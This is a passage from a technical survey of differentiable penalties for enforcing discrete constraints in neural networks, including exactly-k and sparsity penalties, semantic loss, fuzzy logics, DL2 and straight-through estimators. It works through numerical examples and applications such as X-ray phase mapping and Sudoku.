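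### Why graded violations train better

The same Fourier transform also gives the probability of a violation, which could be used as the penalty instead. Bu and colleagues report that the expected distance performs better in practice because it distinguishes between different levels of violation. This advantage comes from the difference between the two penalties' gradients.

Let M be the number of switches that are on among all switches except switch i. For exactly k, the derivatives with respect to pᵢ are

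- Pr[M = k] − Pr[M = k − 1] for the probability of a violation,
- Pr[M ≥ k] − Pr[M < k] for the expected distance.

The derivative of the probability that exactly k switches are on, taken with respect to switch i's probability, is zero unless there is a chance that k or k − 1 of the other switches are on. In those cases, switch i alone decides whether the rule holds. If k = 2 and all four switches are on, turning one off leaves three, which still violates the rule, so this derivative is zero. The expected distance from k falls from 2 to 1, so its derivative is 1.

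The difference is extreme with many switches. If 100 switches are at 0.5 and k = 10, the probability of a violation rounds to 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic, and its derivative is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The derivative of the expected distance is almost exactly 1, so training lowers every probability. This far from the target, the expected distance and the plain count penalty are both practically 40. They differ near the target, where the count penalty vanishes but the expected distance still penalises probabilities that haven't settled near 0 or 1.

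The expected distance doesn't remove every flat spot. With four switches at 0.5 and k = 2, its gradient is also zero, because for each switch, the other three are as likely to reach the target as to fall short of it. But this is a saddle point, where moving one switch to 0.6 and another to 0.4 lowers the expected distance from 0.75 to 0.74, while the count penalty stays at zero.

A single exactly-k rule also creates no local minima among the discrete outputs that violate it. If too many switches are on, turning any of them off lowers the distance by 1, and if too few are on, turning one on does the same. Undecided switches can also be set to 0 or 1, one at a time, without raising the expected distance, because it is linear in each pᵢ. Escape from local minima is no longer guaranteed when there are several overlapping rules or a task loss to minimize as well.

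Bu and colleagues tested the penalty on facility location, which involves choosing a fixed number of sites to minimize the total distance from each place to its nearest site. Over five groups of problems, the fastest version of their method produced total distances about 4% above the best result, compared with 30% for an older method with a cruder objective. Their method also rounds greedily, unlike the older one, so the penalty may account for only part of the gain. On maximum coverage, which involves choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible, a greedy algorithm without a neural network reached 99% of the best score in about a fifth of the time their fastest version took.

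### At most k non-zero entries

A network's output can also be a list of amounts, such as the shares of ingredients in a mixture. k-sparsity requires that at most k of these amounts are non-zero. The shares come out of a softmax and sum to one, so they look like a categorical output, but (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) now means equal amounts of two ingredients, whereas in a Sudoku cell it means the digit is still undecided.

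The usual way to make a vector sparse is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This has no effect on a categorical output, because the entries are non-negative and sum to one, so the penalty is always 1 and its gradient with respect to the scores is zero.

In the 2019 version of Deep Reasoning Networks, Chen and colleagues use entropy instead. Training minimises

max{H(P), c}, with c < log k.

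The penalty lowers the entropy when it is above the threshold c and has zero gradient when it is below. The choice of threshold is based on the fact that a distribution with at most k non-zero entries has entropy at most log k. However, a distribution with more than k non-zero entries can also have entropy below log k, and a threshold strictly below log k penalizes some valid outputs.

Both errors appear with k = 2 and a threshold of c = 0.6, which is below log k = 0.693. The output (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has four non-zero entries, but its entropy is only 0.168, so it passes under any threshold above that value. The output (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is valid, but its entropy of 0.693 exceeds c, so training pushes it towards a less even mixture. The penalty applies to every two-part mixture more even than about 71 to 29.

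| | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.168 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Entropy above c = 0.6 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.786 |
| Share outside the two largest | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

A lower threshold can guarantee sparsity, but only by excluding most mixtures. Suppose we count only shares of at least 1%. The lowest entropy with three such shares is 0.112, for the mixture (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). A threshold below 0.112 therefore guarantees at most two such shares, but it also penalises any two-part mixture more even than about 98 to 2.

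The journal version, *Automating Crystal-Structure Phase Mapping* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021), states that an entropy below log k does not guarantee k-sparsity. Its method starts the threshold at log k, so the penalty initially no longer applies to an even mixture of k parts. During training, the program counts the shares above 1%. If there are more than k and the entropy is already below the threshold, the program lowers the threshold until at most k shares exceed 1%. The count has no gradient, but the program uses it only to decide when the entropy penalty should resume.

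Even with a lower threshold, the penalty doesn't identify which share to remove. Take (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) with k = 3, which has one share too many and an entropy of 0.428. As in a Sudoku cell, training raises only the scores of shares above e^(−0.428) = 0.65. The derivatives for the three small shares are 0.128, 0.092 and 0.070, so the score of the 0.05 share falls fastest, although the 0.02 share is the obvious one to drop. The other terms in the loss have to preserve the shares that belong in the mixture. Chen and colleagues say that the penalty works well in practice when combined with such terms, particularly the input reconstruction error.

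A more direct penalty is the total share outside the k largest entries. It is zero exactly when at most k entries are non-zero, however evenly they divide the mixture. In the last example it is 0.02, and gradient descent lowers only the score of the fourth share. However, the penalty reinforces whichever k entries are largest, so applying it too early in training can select the wrong ones.

### Exact zeros in outputs and weights

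Softmax outputs are never exactly zero, whatever the penalty, so any count of non-zero entries depends on a cut-off such as 1%. Sparsemax, a replacement for softmax, can produce exact zeros. It subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the results sum to one. For the scores 2.4, 2, 0.2 and 0, that number is 1.7, and the output is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Softmax gives (0.53, 0.36, 0.06, 0.05).

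Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter α that gives softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. At α = 1.5, it halves the scores, subtracts a number, replaces negative results with zero and squares the rest. In the example, the halved scores are 1.2, 1, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting 0.4 leaves only two positive results, 0.8 and 0.6, so the output is (0.64, 0.36, 0, 0).

Both functions can produce k-sparse outputs, but neither enforces a particular k. If the four scores are equal, both return (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and for the scores 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, sparsemax returns (0.325, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225). A rule allowing at most k nonzero entries therefore still needs a penalty or a hard selection of the k largest scores. An entry at exactly zero also has no gradient with respect to its own score, so if training drops an ingredient by mistake, it can come back only if changes elsewhere in the network happen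 to raise its score or lower the others.

A network's weights don't sum to a fixed total, so an L1 penalty does make them sparse, but it also shrinks the weights that remain non-zero. Stochastic L0 gates, named after the L0 count of non-zero entries, avoid this shrinkage. The network multiplies each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the expected number of non-zero gates.

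The common "hard concrete" gate can be exactly zero and still provide a useful gradient. It draws a number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With the usual settings and a neutral parameter, the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. The probability that it is non-zero varies smoothly with the parameter, so training can lower it.

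Like the plain count penalty for switches, this penalty depends only on the expected number, but here that rarely matters. With a million independent gates, each non-zero half of the time, the number of non-zero gates has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, or 0.1% of the mean. That deviation is negligible when the goal is to shrink a network by half, though a rule that requires exactly two out of four switches to be on allows none. The penalty weight controls the final number only indirectly, so reaching a particular target takes some tuning.

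### Counting phases in X-ray patterns

Chen and colleagues developed the entropy threshold for crystal-structure phase mapping, a problem in materials science. Researchers coat a plate with a thin film in which the proportions of three metals vary from place to place. They measure an X-ray diffraction pattern at several hundred points and try to work out which phases, or crystal structures, each pattern contains. Each phase produces a characteristic set of peaks, but peaks from different phases overlap, and they shift when atoms of one element replace those of another in a crystal (alloying).

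Gibbs' phase rule allows at most three phases to coexist at any point of such a system at fixed temperature and pressure, or two where alloying occurs. Even with this limit, 159 candidate phases give 670,079 possible sets of one to three phases for a single pattern.

The network receives a pattern and outputs each candidate phase's share and the widths, heights and shifts of its peaks. A fixed formula then rebuilds the pattern from these numbers and each phase's known peak positions, and the loss measures the difference between the rebuilt and measured patterns. The entropy threshold starts at log 3. Where the peak shifts of neighbouring points differ by more than 0.001, the program treats this as alloying and lowers the threshold to log 2. Another penalty keeps the shares at neighbouring points similar, because each combination of phases should occupy one connected region.

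The network fitted one of the measured patterns with three phases at 67%, 28% and 3%. Their entropy is about 0.73, which is between log 2 = 0.693 and log 3 = 1.099. To guarantee at most three phases above 1%, the threshold would have to be below 0.168, which would heavily penalize this valid mixture.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two metal-oxide systems. The aluminium-lithium-iron (Al-Li-Fe) system is synthetic, with 231 patterns, six phases and a known answer. The bismuth-copper-vanadium (Bi-Cu-V) system comes from real measurements, and experts had failed to solve it despite considerable effort. The main baseline was IAFD, which splits the patterns into non-negative components and uses an integer-programming solver to enforce the thermodynamic rules. The L1 reconstruction errors were as follows.

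| | Deep Reasoning Networks | IAFD |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Li-Fe, 2019 version | 0.039 | 8.549 |
| Al-Li-Fe, 2021 version | 0.038 | 6.921 |
| Bi-Cu-V, 2019 version | 3.993 | 10.580 |
| Bi-Cu-V, 2021 version | 3.916 | 11.254 |

The two Bi-Cu-V results are not directly comparable because the 2019 version lists 353 patterns and the 2021 version lists 307. The lead over IAFD is large in both.

In the 2021 results, Deep Reasoning Networks and IAFD both satisfied the phase limit, its stricter form for alloys and the connectivity rule at 100% of points in both systems, so the phase limit itself doesn't explain this lead. On Al-Li-Fe, IAFD scored 80.6% for identifying the phases, compared with 100% for Deep Reasoning Networks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the known peak positions, which their network uses throughout, whereas IAFD uses them only to interpret its finished components.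 The comparison therefore tests the entropy penalty and this additional knowledge together.

The limit does not hold automatically. NMF-k splits patterns in a similar way but doesn't enforce the rules, and when Chen and colleagues set it to find 13 phases in Bi-Cu-V, only 52.4% of the points satisfied the limit. The 100% for Deep Reasoning Networks also depends on a final step that removes every share below 1%.

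Bi-Cu-V has no known answer, so its solution had to be checked another way. The 2019 version reports that materials scientists examined it thoroughly and approved it. The 2021 version describes how the team checked the 13 phases and 19 combinations that the network found. For each phase, team members looked at representative patterns, confirmed that all the expected peaks were there, and checked that no other known phase could explain those peaks. This is good evidence that the 13 phases exist in the film. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the network may still have missed a phase at some points, although the low reconstruction error suggests that this is not a major problem.

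The sparsity rule is also not enough to interpret a single pattern. When Chen and colleagues ran the network on each Bi-Cu-V pattern separately, without the rules that involve neighbouring points, it found the same phases as the full version for only 27% of the patterns. On Al-Li-Fe, the network needed about 150 patterns to come close to the correct answer.

### How newer work limits the phases

Several newer programs search through combinations of phases instead of penalising a soft mixture. *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research* (Chang, Ament and colleagues, 2023; published in npj Computational Materials in 2025) presents CrystalShift, which needs no training. It uses a tree search that tries the most promising combinations first, then estimates the probability of each by Bayesian model comparison. This generally makes a combination with an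 additional phase less probable unless that phase improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

*XMatcher* (2026) describes a program that strictly limits the number of phases in a result. It takes the eight phases that best match a pattern individually and tries every combination up to a chosen maximum size. For a maximum of three phases, this makes 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 combinations, few enough to fit them all. No result can exceed the limit, so the program needs no threshold or penalty weight to enforce it. However, it may miss a phase that makes up only 3% of a sample, because that phase may not be among the eight best matches.

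*A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) builds on the same program and adds an explicit penalty for unnecessary phases. If the maximum is three phases, the hard limit rules out a fourth, while the penalty discourages a third when two explain the pattern.

Other work uses additional physical evidence. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), an automated search ranks combinations of phases by how well they fit the pattern, how close the phases are to thermodynamic stability, and whether their amounts agree with the known composition of the sample. An unnecessary phase will often disrupt that agreement. *Combinatorial Survey of Structural Phase Distribution and Magnetism in Fe-Ge-Te* (2026) reports a coarser analysis that groups whole patterns from iron, germanium and tellurium films by similarity. This is enough to find the boundaries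 between regions with different structures without counting the phases at each point.

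## Penalties for logical formulas

Many rules involve more than counting. For example, a rule may require a set of road segments to form a route between two towns, or a nurse who works the night shift to have the next morning off. We can write such a rule as a Boolean formula, which joins true-or-false variables with *and*, *or* and *not*.

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by *or*. The rule that exactly one of a, b and c is true takes four clauses, all of which must hold:

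- a or b or c
- not a or not b
- not a or not c
- not b or not c

We can also list the three permitted cases and join them by *or*: (a and not b and not c) or (b and not a and not c) or (c and not a and not b). The same assignments satisfy both versions, but some penalties give the two versions different values once the variables become probabilities.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a penalty that doesn't depend on how the formula is written. (This is a different Xu from the one behind ConsFormer.) As with the cardinality penalties, each variable is a switch that is independently on with probability pᵢ. Semantic loss is minus the log of the probability that the formula α holds:

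L(α, p) = −log Σₓ Π(i on in x) pᵢ · Π(i off in x) (1 − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all assignments x that satisfy α.

Consider the constraint that exactly one of three variables is true, when the network gives them probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The probability that only the first is true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, and the probability for each of the other two is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. The total is 0.684, so the loss is −ln 0.684 = 0.380. At (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), each case has probability 4/27, the total is 0.444, and the loss is 0.811.

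Xu and colleagues derive this definition from axioms. One axiom is that a stricter formula never has a lower loss. Two equivalent formulas are each at least as strict as the other, so their losses must be equal. Others are that the loss for a single variable is the ordinary cross-entropy, and that the losses of two formulas add up when they share no variables. The axioms make e^(−L) behave like a probability, and semantic loss is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant factor.

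Semantic loss passes the three tests for a penalty. It is zero for every valid discrete output and infinite for every invalid one. It can be zero for a soft output only if every discrete output that can be sampled from it is valid, so such zeros are harmless.

Taking the logarithm also fixes the vanishing gradient of the probability of a violation. In the earlier example of 100 switches at 0.5, exactly ten of which should be on, semantic loss has a derivative of 1.6, because the log divides the gradient by the tiny probability that the rule holds. But semantic loss, like the expected distance, has saddle points, such as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

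*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses the same probability to score language models, and compares it with the value it would have if every variable were equally likely to be true or false. For the constraint that exactly one of three variables is true, this baseline is 3/8.

In classification, softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so sampling from the output always gives exactly one class. Semantic loss still has an effect because it treats each class as an independent yes-or-no variable, and exactly one of these variables is certain to be true only if the output is one-hot. The loss therefore works much like an entropy penalty, pushing the network toward confident predictions even on unlabeled images.

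Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using only 100 labelled images. The network scored 78.46% without a penalty, 96.27% with an entropy penalty and 98.38% with semantic loss. But *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) reports only 85.3% for the semantic loss implementation on a different training schedule. The small lead of semantic loss over the entropy penalty may therefore depend on training details.

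### Compiling the formula into a circuit

Listing every satisfying assignment soon becomes impractical. Xu and colleagues instead compile the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates before training starts. They then replace each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition, and feed in the network's probabilities. This gives the exact probability if the circuit has two properties:

- The inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.
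- At most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time, so adding their probabilities counts nothing twice.

The original clauses have neither property. For example, if a and b are independent and have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, adding these gives 0.9 for "a or b", but the correct value is 0.82 because both can be true.

A good circuit saves work by reusing intermediate results. For the exactly-one rule, it can go through the variables in order and keep just two running totals: the probability that none has been on so far, and the probability that exactly one has. For (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first total goes from 0.2 to 0.18 to 0.162, and the second from 0.8 to 0.74 to 0.684. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of variables, compared with quadratically for the written-out formula. A second pass in reverse gives all the derivatives.

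This does not make every formula manageable. In *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out that computing the probability is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of a formula. In the worst case, the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. Compilation works in practice when the same subproblems recur, as they do in the running totals.

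A small circuit may be enough for a large output if the rule is local. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to generate Super Mario Bros. levels, where the pieces of a pipe have to fit together. They applied the same rule to every 2×2 window instead of compiling one formula for the whole level.

Sudoku's rules are harder to split into independent parts. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) breaks the rules of a 9×9 puzzle into 810 conditions, each requiring two cells to differ. The probability of each condition is easy to compute, but the conditions share cells, so multiplying their probabilities gives only an approximation. If each of the four cells in a row takes one of four values uniformly and independently, any two cells differ with probability ¾. Multiplying over the six pairs gives 0.178, almost twice the true probability of 0.094 that the row is valid.

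*Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) presents approximate counting algorithms for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of cases joined by *or*. The algorithms have guaranteed accuracy and are at least a thousand times faster than earlier methods. A violation of a set of clauses can be written in DNF because it means that the first clause fails, or the second, and so on. However, semantic loss uses the probability that no clause fails. Early in training, that probability may be one in a million, and even a 1% error in the probability of a violation would be far larger than the probability itself.

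### Paths and sushi rankings

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on two problems with strict rules, deliberately using simple networks.

In the first task, the network has to find the shortest path between two points of a 4×4 grid after a third of the grid's 24 edges are randomly removed. It outputs a probability for each edge, and the constraint is that the chosen edges form a simple path between the two points. Of the 1,600 examples, 60% were for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

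The second uses the preferences of 5,000 people for ten types of sushi. The network predicts a person's ranking of four types from their ranking of the other six. It outputs a 4×4 table of probabilities, one for each type in each position, and the rule is that the table is a permutation.

The test results below are in percent. An exact match means the whole output is correct, while "labels correct" counts each edge or table entry separately.

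| | Exact match | Labels correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths, no penalty | 5.62 | 85.91 | 6.99 |
| Grid paths, semantic loss | 28.51 | 83.14 | 69.89 |
| Sushi rankings, no penalty | 1.01 | 75.78 | 2.72 |
| Sushi rankings, semantic loss | 13.59 | 72.43 | 55.28 |

Semantic loss made valid outputs ten times as common for paths and twenty times as common for rankings. Exact matches also rose sharply, although the share of correct labels fell slightly. That share is a poor measure here because a correct ranking has four entries on and twelve off, so a table with every entry off gets 75% of its labels right, almost as many as the network without a penalty. Choosing one of the 24 rankings at random would give an exact match 4.2% of the time, more often than the network without a penalty and about a third as often as the network with semantic loss.

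Even with semantic loss, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings broke the rule. Of the outputs that satisfied it, only 41% of the paths and 25% of the rankings matched the label. The figure for paths may slightly understate how many were correct, since a grid can have several shortest paths and the label contains only one.

The path result seems reproducible. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different data split and reached 30.75% accuracy.

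### Adding entropy over the valid outputs

A network can have a low semantic loss while its outputs are still uncertain. If at most one of three switches may be on, the output (0.5, 0, 0) has a loss of zero, although the first switch is equally likely to be on or off. An ordinary entropy penalty would discourage this uncertainty, but it can also make the network confident in an invalid output. If exactly one switch must be on and the output is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), each switch is more likely to be off than on, so lowering the entropy of each one moves the output towards (0, 0, 0), which violates the constraint.

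Ahmed and colleagues therefore penalise only the entropy of the valid outputs. They discard the invalid outputs, rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, and take the entropy of the result. At (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the three valid outputs are equally likely, so the entropy is log 3 = 1.099. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), their rescaled probabilities are 0.947, 0.026 and 0.026, and the entropy is 0.243.

The circuit for semantic loss also computes this entropy in one more pass. At an AND gate, the entropies of the inputs add. At an OR gate, the entropy is the probability-weighted average of the inputs' entropies plus the entropy of the choice between them.

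Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds of entropy on the earlier problems and on a third, which uses 10,000 terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. In the third problem, the network receives an image of a map and must mark the path with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 grid. The results are again in percent.

| | Semantic loss | With ordinary entropy | With entropy of valid outputs |
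|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths: exact match | 28.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| Grid paths: labels correct | 83.1 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Grid paths: rule satisfied | 69.9 | 75.2 | 91.6 |
| Sushi: exact match | 15.0 | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| Sushi: labels correct | 72.4 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| Sushi: rule satisfied | 69.8 | 80.2 | 96.0 |
| Warcraft: exact match | 50.9 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| Warcraft: labels correct | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
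| Warcraft: rule satisfied | 67.4 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The sushi results for semantic loss alone differ from those reported in 2018, when 55.28% of the rankings were valid, so only results within this table can be safely compared. On the first two problems, adding a penalty on the entropy of the valid outputs greatly increased the share of outputs that satisfied the rule but produced only a few more exact matches. On Warcraft, it raised exact matches by 4.1 percentage points and valid paths by only 2.4. Without any penalty, the Warcraft network produced 44.8% exact matches and 56.9% valid paths.

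### When the outputs depend on each other

Semantic loss assumes that the switches are independent given the input, so the outputs have the same limitation as the Sudoku tables. If a red and a green light must not both be on, for example, independent outputs cannot represent an even chance of red or green without also giving some probability to both being on.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defends the independence assumption with a traffic-light example. Two networks each look at a picture of one light, and each pair of pictures is labeled only with whether the rule holds. If it does, the loss is −log of the probability that the rule holds, and otherwise it is −log of the probability that it fails. Independent outputs are enough when each picture clearly shows whether its light is on, but they are a restriction when the input leaves several combinations open.

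Autoregressive networks, such as language models, avoid the restriction by producing an output one item at a time, with each probability depending on the earlier choices. For these networks, the circuit no longer gives the exact probability, because its AND gates multiply probabilities as if the items were independent. Suppose a network outputs two bits. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second copies it 90% of the time. The bits differ with probability 0.1, but each bit is 1 with probability 0.5, so treating them as independent gives 0.5 instead.

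In 2023, Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck proposed a pseudo-semantic loss for this case. It draws a complete output from the network and computes the probability of each item given all the others in that sample. It then treats these probabilities as independent and feeds them into the circuit. If the sample is 1 1, each bit has a 0.9 probability of being 1 given the other, so the estimated probability that they differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This is much closer to 0.1, but the approximation is good only near typical samples. For the rare sample 1 0, the estimate is 0.82.

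*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses language models to write the formulas, then adds them to training through semantic loss. Only one of the generated formulas reduced the consistency of predictions, by 0.23. A faulty formula may do limited damage here because the labels still influence training.

### Fuzzy logic and DL2

Fuzzy logic gives every variable a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces *and*, *or* and *not* with simple arithmetic, without using circuits. In both common versions below, "not a" is 1 − a.

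| | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |

The amount of computation grows only with the length of the formula, but the result now depends on how the formula is written. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the Łukasiewicz value of "a or b or c" is min(1, 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1. The value of "not a or not b" is min(1, 0.2 + 0.9) = 1, and the other two clauses also have value 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied. The same is true of every softmax output, including (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), because the three probabilities sum to 1 and no two of them can sum to more. The penalty is therefore constant and its gradient is zero.

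Xu and colleagues found this problem on MNIST. They tried two fuzzy encodings of the exactly-one rule, but one had a constant value and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither was useful for training. Their appendix prints the first encoding as a formula that requires exactly *two* of three variables to be true. That formula has a Łukasiewicz value of 0 for every softmax output, so the constant may come from the misplaced negations. With the negations placed correctly, the value does vary. It is 0.6 at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but 0 whenever no probability exceeds one half.

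DL2, a system by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), uses losses instead of degrees of truth. Its basic conditions are comparisons between numbers, where s ≤ t has a loss of max(s − t, 0) and s = t has a loss of |s − t|. It adds the losses of conditions joined by *and* and multiplies the losses of those joined by *or*. It moves negations inwards until they reach a comparison, so "not (s ≤ t)" becomes t < s. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 has no separate rule for "if a then b" and translates it as "not a or b". Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero if and only if the constraint is satisfied.

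For the rule that two variables are both 1, the DL2 loss can provide a useful gradient where the Łukasiewicz value does not. At (0.2, 0.2), the Łukasiewicz value is max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0, and it stays at 0 after any small change, so its gradient is zero. The DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent on it raises both variables.

To translate the exactly-one rule, we can write "a is true" as a = 1 and "a is false" as a = 0, with losses of 1 − a and a. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the four clauses have losses of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, another 0.08, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.332. The table below compares the translations. The DL2 row contains losses, so lower is better, while in the other rows 1 means fully satisfied.

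| | Clauses at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Cases at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Clauses at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Cases at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Product | 0.702 | 0.661 | 0.494 | 0.382 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| DL2 loss | 0.332 | 1.296 | 0.630 | 2.370 |

In the DL2 loss for a set of clauses, each product is the probability that independent draws violate the corresponding clause, so the sum is the expected number of violated clauses. This sum is never less than the probability of breaking the rule, which is 0.316 and 0.556 for these two outputs, respectively. The DL2 loss can therefore serve as a substitute that takes less computation than semantic loss when the circuit would be too large.

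However, the DL2 theorem covers only the constraint as written. If we write the exactly-one rule as a + b + c = 1, the loss is the plain count penalty, which is zero at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The guarantee applies to the discrete rule only if each literal requires its variable to be exactly 0 or 1.

DL2 can also express rules that semantic loss can't, because it can compare numbers. For example, on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Fischer and colleagues required the total probability of all the human classes, such as baby, boy and woman, to be either very small or very large. DL2 can also enforce a rule on inputs outside the training set. It searches near each training example for an input that violates the rule, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on that input.

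Ahmed and colleagues compared semantic loss with product logic on the task of finding entities in a text and the relations between them. The formula specifies which types of entity each relation can connect. With ten labelled examples per relation on ACE05, a collection of texts from several genres, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 13.66 without the rules, 19.22 with product logic, 22.23 with semantic loss, and 26.41 when a term for the entropy of the valid outputs was added to semantic loss. On the scientific texts of SciERC, product logic was marginally ahead with three labels (6.50 to 6.47) and with fifteen (13.38 to 12.97), although they report that semantic loss is better across the board. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

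### The formula for SAT in Deep Reasoning Networks

The 2019 version of Deep Reasoning Networks includes a relaxation for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding an assignment that makes every clause true. Each variable has a probability pᵢ of being true, and its negation has the value 1 − pᵢ. If sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j, the formula as printed is to minimise

−Σⱼ leaky_relu(1 − sⱼ) + λ Σᵢ H(Pᵢ).

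Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, often 0.01. The entropy term, with weight λ, pushes each variable towards true or false.

The first minus sign appears to be a mistake. A clause contributes −1 if all its literals are false (sⱼ = 0) and 0 if one is true, so minimising the printed formula would favour violated clauses. Chen and colleagues explain in the text that training should *maximise* the sum of the literals, and that the leaky ReLU discourages increasing it beyond 1. Minimising the formula without the first minus sign does this.

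The corrected clause term is almost the same as a Łukasiewicz translation. With an ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it would be max(0, 1 − sⱼ), or exactly 1 minus the Łukasiewicz value of the clause. It therefore has the same weakness. For the exactly-one rule, the clause terms add up to −0.01 both at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Only the entropy differs, summing to 1.15 for the first output and 1.91 for the second.

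The leak also lowers the loss by 0.01 for each true literal beyond the first in a clause, so a hundred of these extra literals offset one violated clause. The largest random problems that Chen and colleagues tried had 430 clauses of three literals each, enough for several hundred extra true literals, so an assignment that violates a clause could have a lower loss than one that satisfies them all. An ordinary ReLU prevents this but provides no gradient once a clause's sum reaches 1.

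### Checking the discrete output with straight-through estimators

All the penalties so far are computed from probabilities between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues instead round each probability to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and check the clauses on the result. Because rounding has no useful gradient, they treat its derivative as 1 during backpropagation. This method, called a straight-through estimator, was originally used to train networks with binary weights.

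Their loss, CL-STE, has three parts:

- The first is the share of clauses that the rounded output violates. Its gradient favours the literals in those clauses.
- The second always has the value zero, but its gradient reinforces the current values of variables in satisfied clauses.
- The third counts violated clauses in which the known facts leave only one possibility. If a Sudoku row already contains a 9, for example, no other cell in that row can hold one.

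A further term keeps the network's raw scores small, because softmax and similar functions barely respond to changes in very large scores.

Yang and colleagues give an example with the clauses "not a or not b or c" and "not a or b", where a is known to be true. The network outputs 0.1 for b and 0.9 for c, which round to 0 and 1, so the second clause fails. The first part of the loss pushes b up with a strength of ½, and the second pushes it down by the same amount because b = 0 helps to satisfy the other clause. These two cancel, and the third part pushes b up with a strength of 1 because b must be true when a is true.

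Without known facts, the gradient can point the wrong way. Under the constraint that exactly one of a, b and c is true, the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) rounds to (1, 0, 0), which satisfies all four clauses, and the gradient raises the first probability and lowers the others. But (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) rounds to (0, 0, 0), which violates "a or b or c". That clause pushes each probability up by ¼, while the two satisfied clauses that contain the variable together push it down by ½. Training would therefore lower all three probabilities, or leave them unchanged if they come from a softmax, where equal pushes cancel out.

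The results are consistent with this. When a graph neural network was trained on 30,000 solved Sudokus, the deductions and the limit on raw scores together produced most of the improvement from the three parts. With 60,000 puzzles, a squared count penalty helped more than CL-STE, probably because the network could learn the simple deductions from that much data.

CL-STE's main advantage is speed, because it handles each clause separately and runs efficiently on graphics processors. In one test, a network learns to read handwritten digits given only their sum. For two single digits, CL-STE reached 97.48% accuracy in 22 seconds, while DeepProbLog, which compiles circuits, reached 98.36% in 2,565 seconds. For sums of three-digit numbers, CL-STE reached 97.78% in 402 seconds, and DeepProbLog did not finish within 24 hours.

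Yang and colleagues also used CL-STE, with 8,991 clauses, to train a network on 9×9 Sudokus without showing it the solutions. The network solved 93.7% of the test puzzles when it filled in one cell at a time, starting with the most certain, but only 2.38% when it filled in all the cells at once. NeurASP, which calls a symbolic solver during training, took sixteen times as long to train the same network, which then solved 66.5% one cell at a time and 1.69% all at once. These puzzles had 43 given digits on average. On a harder set with 17 to 34 given digits, the network trained with CL-STE solved 27.37%, even when it filled in one cell at a time.

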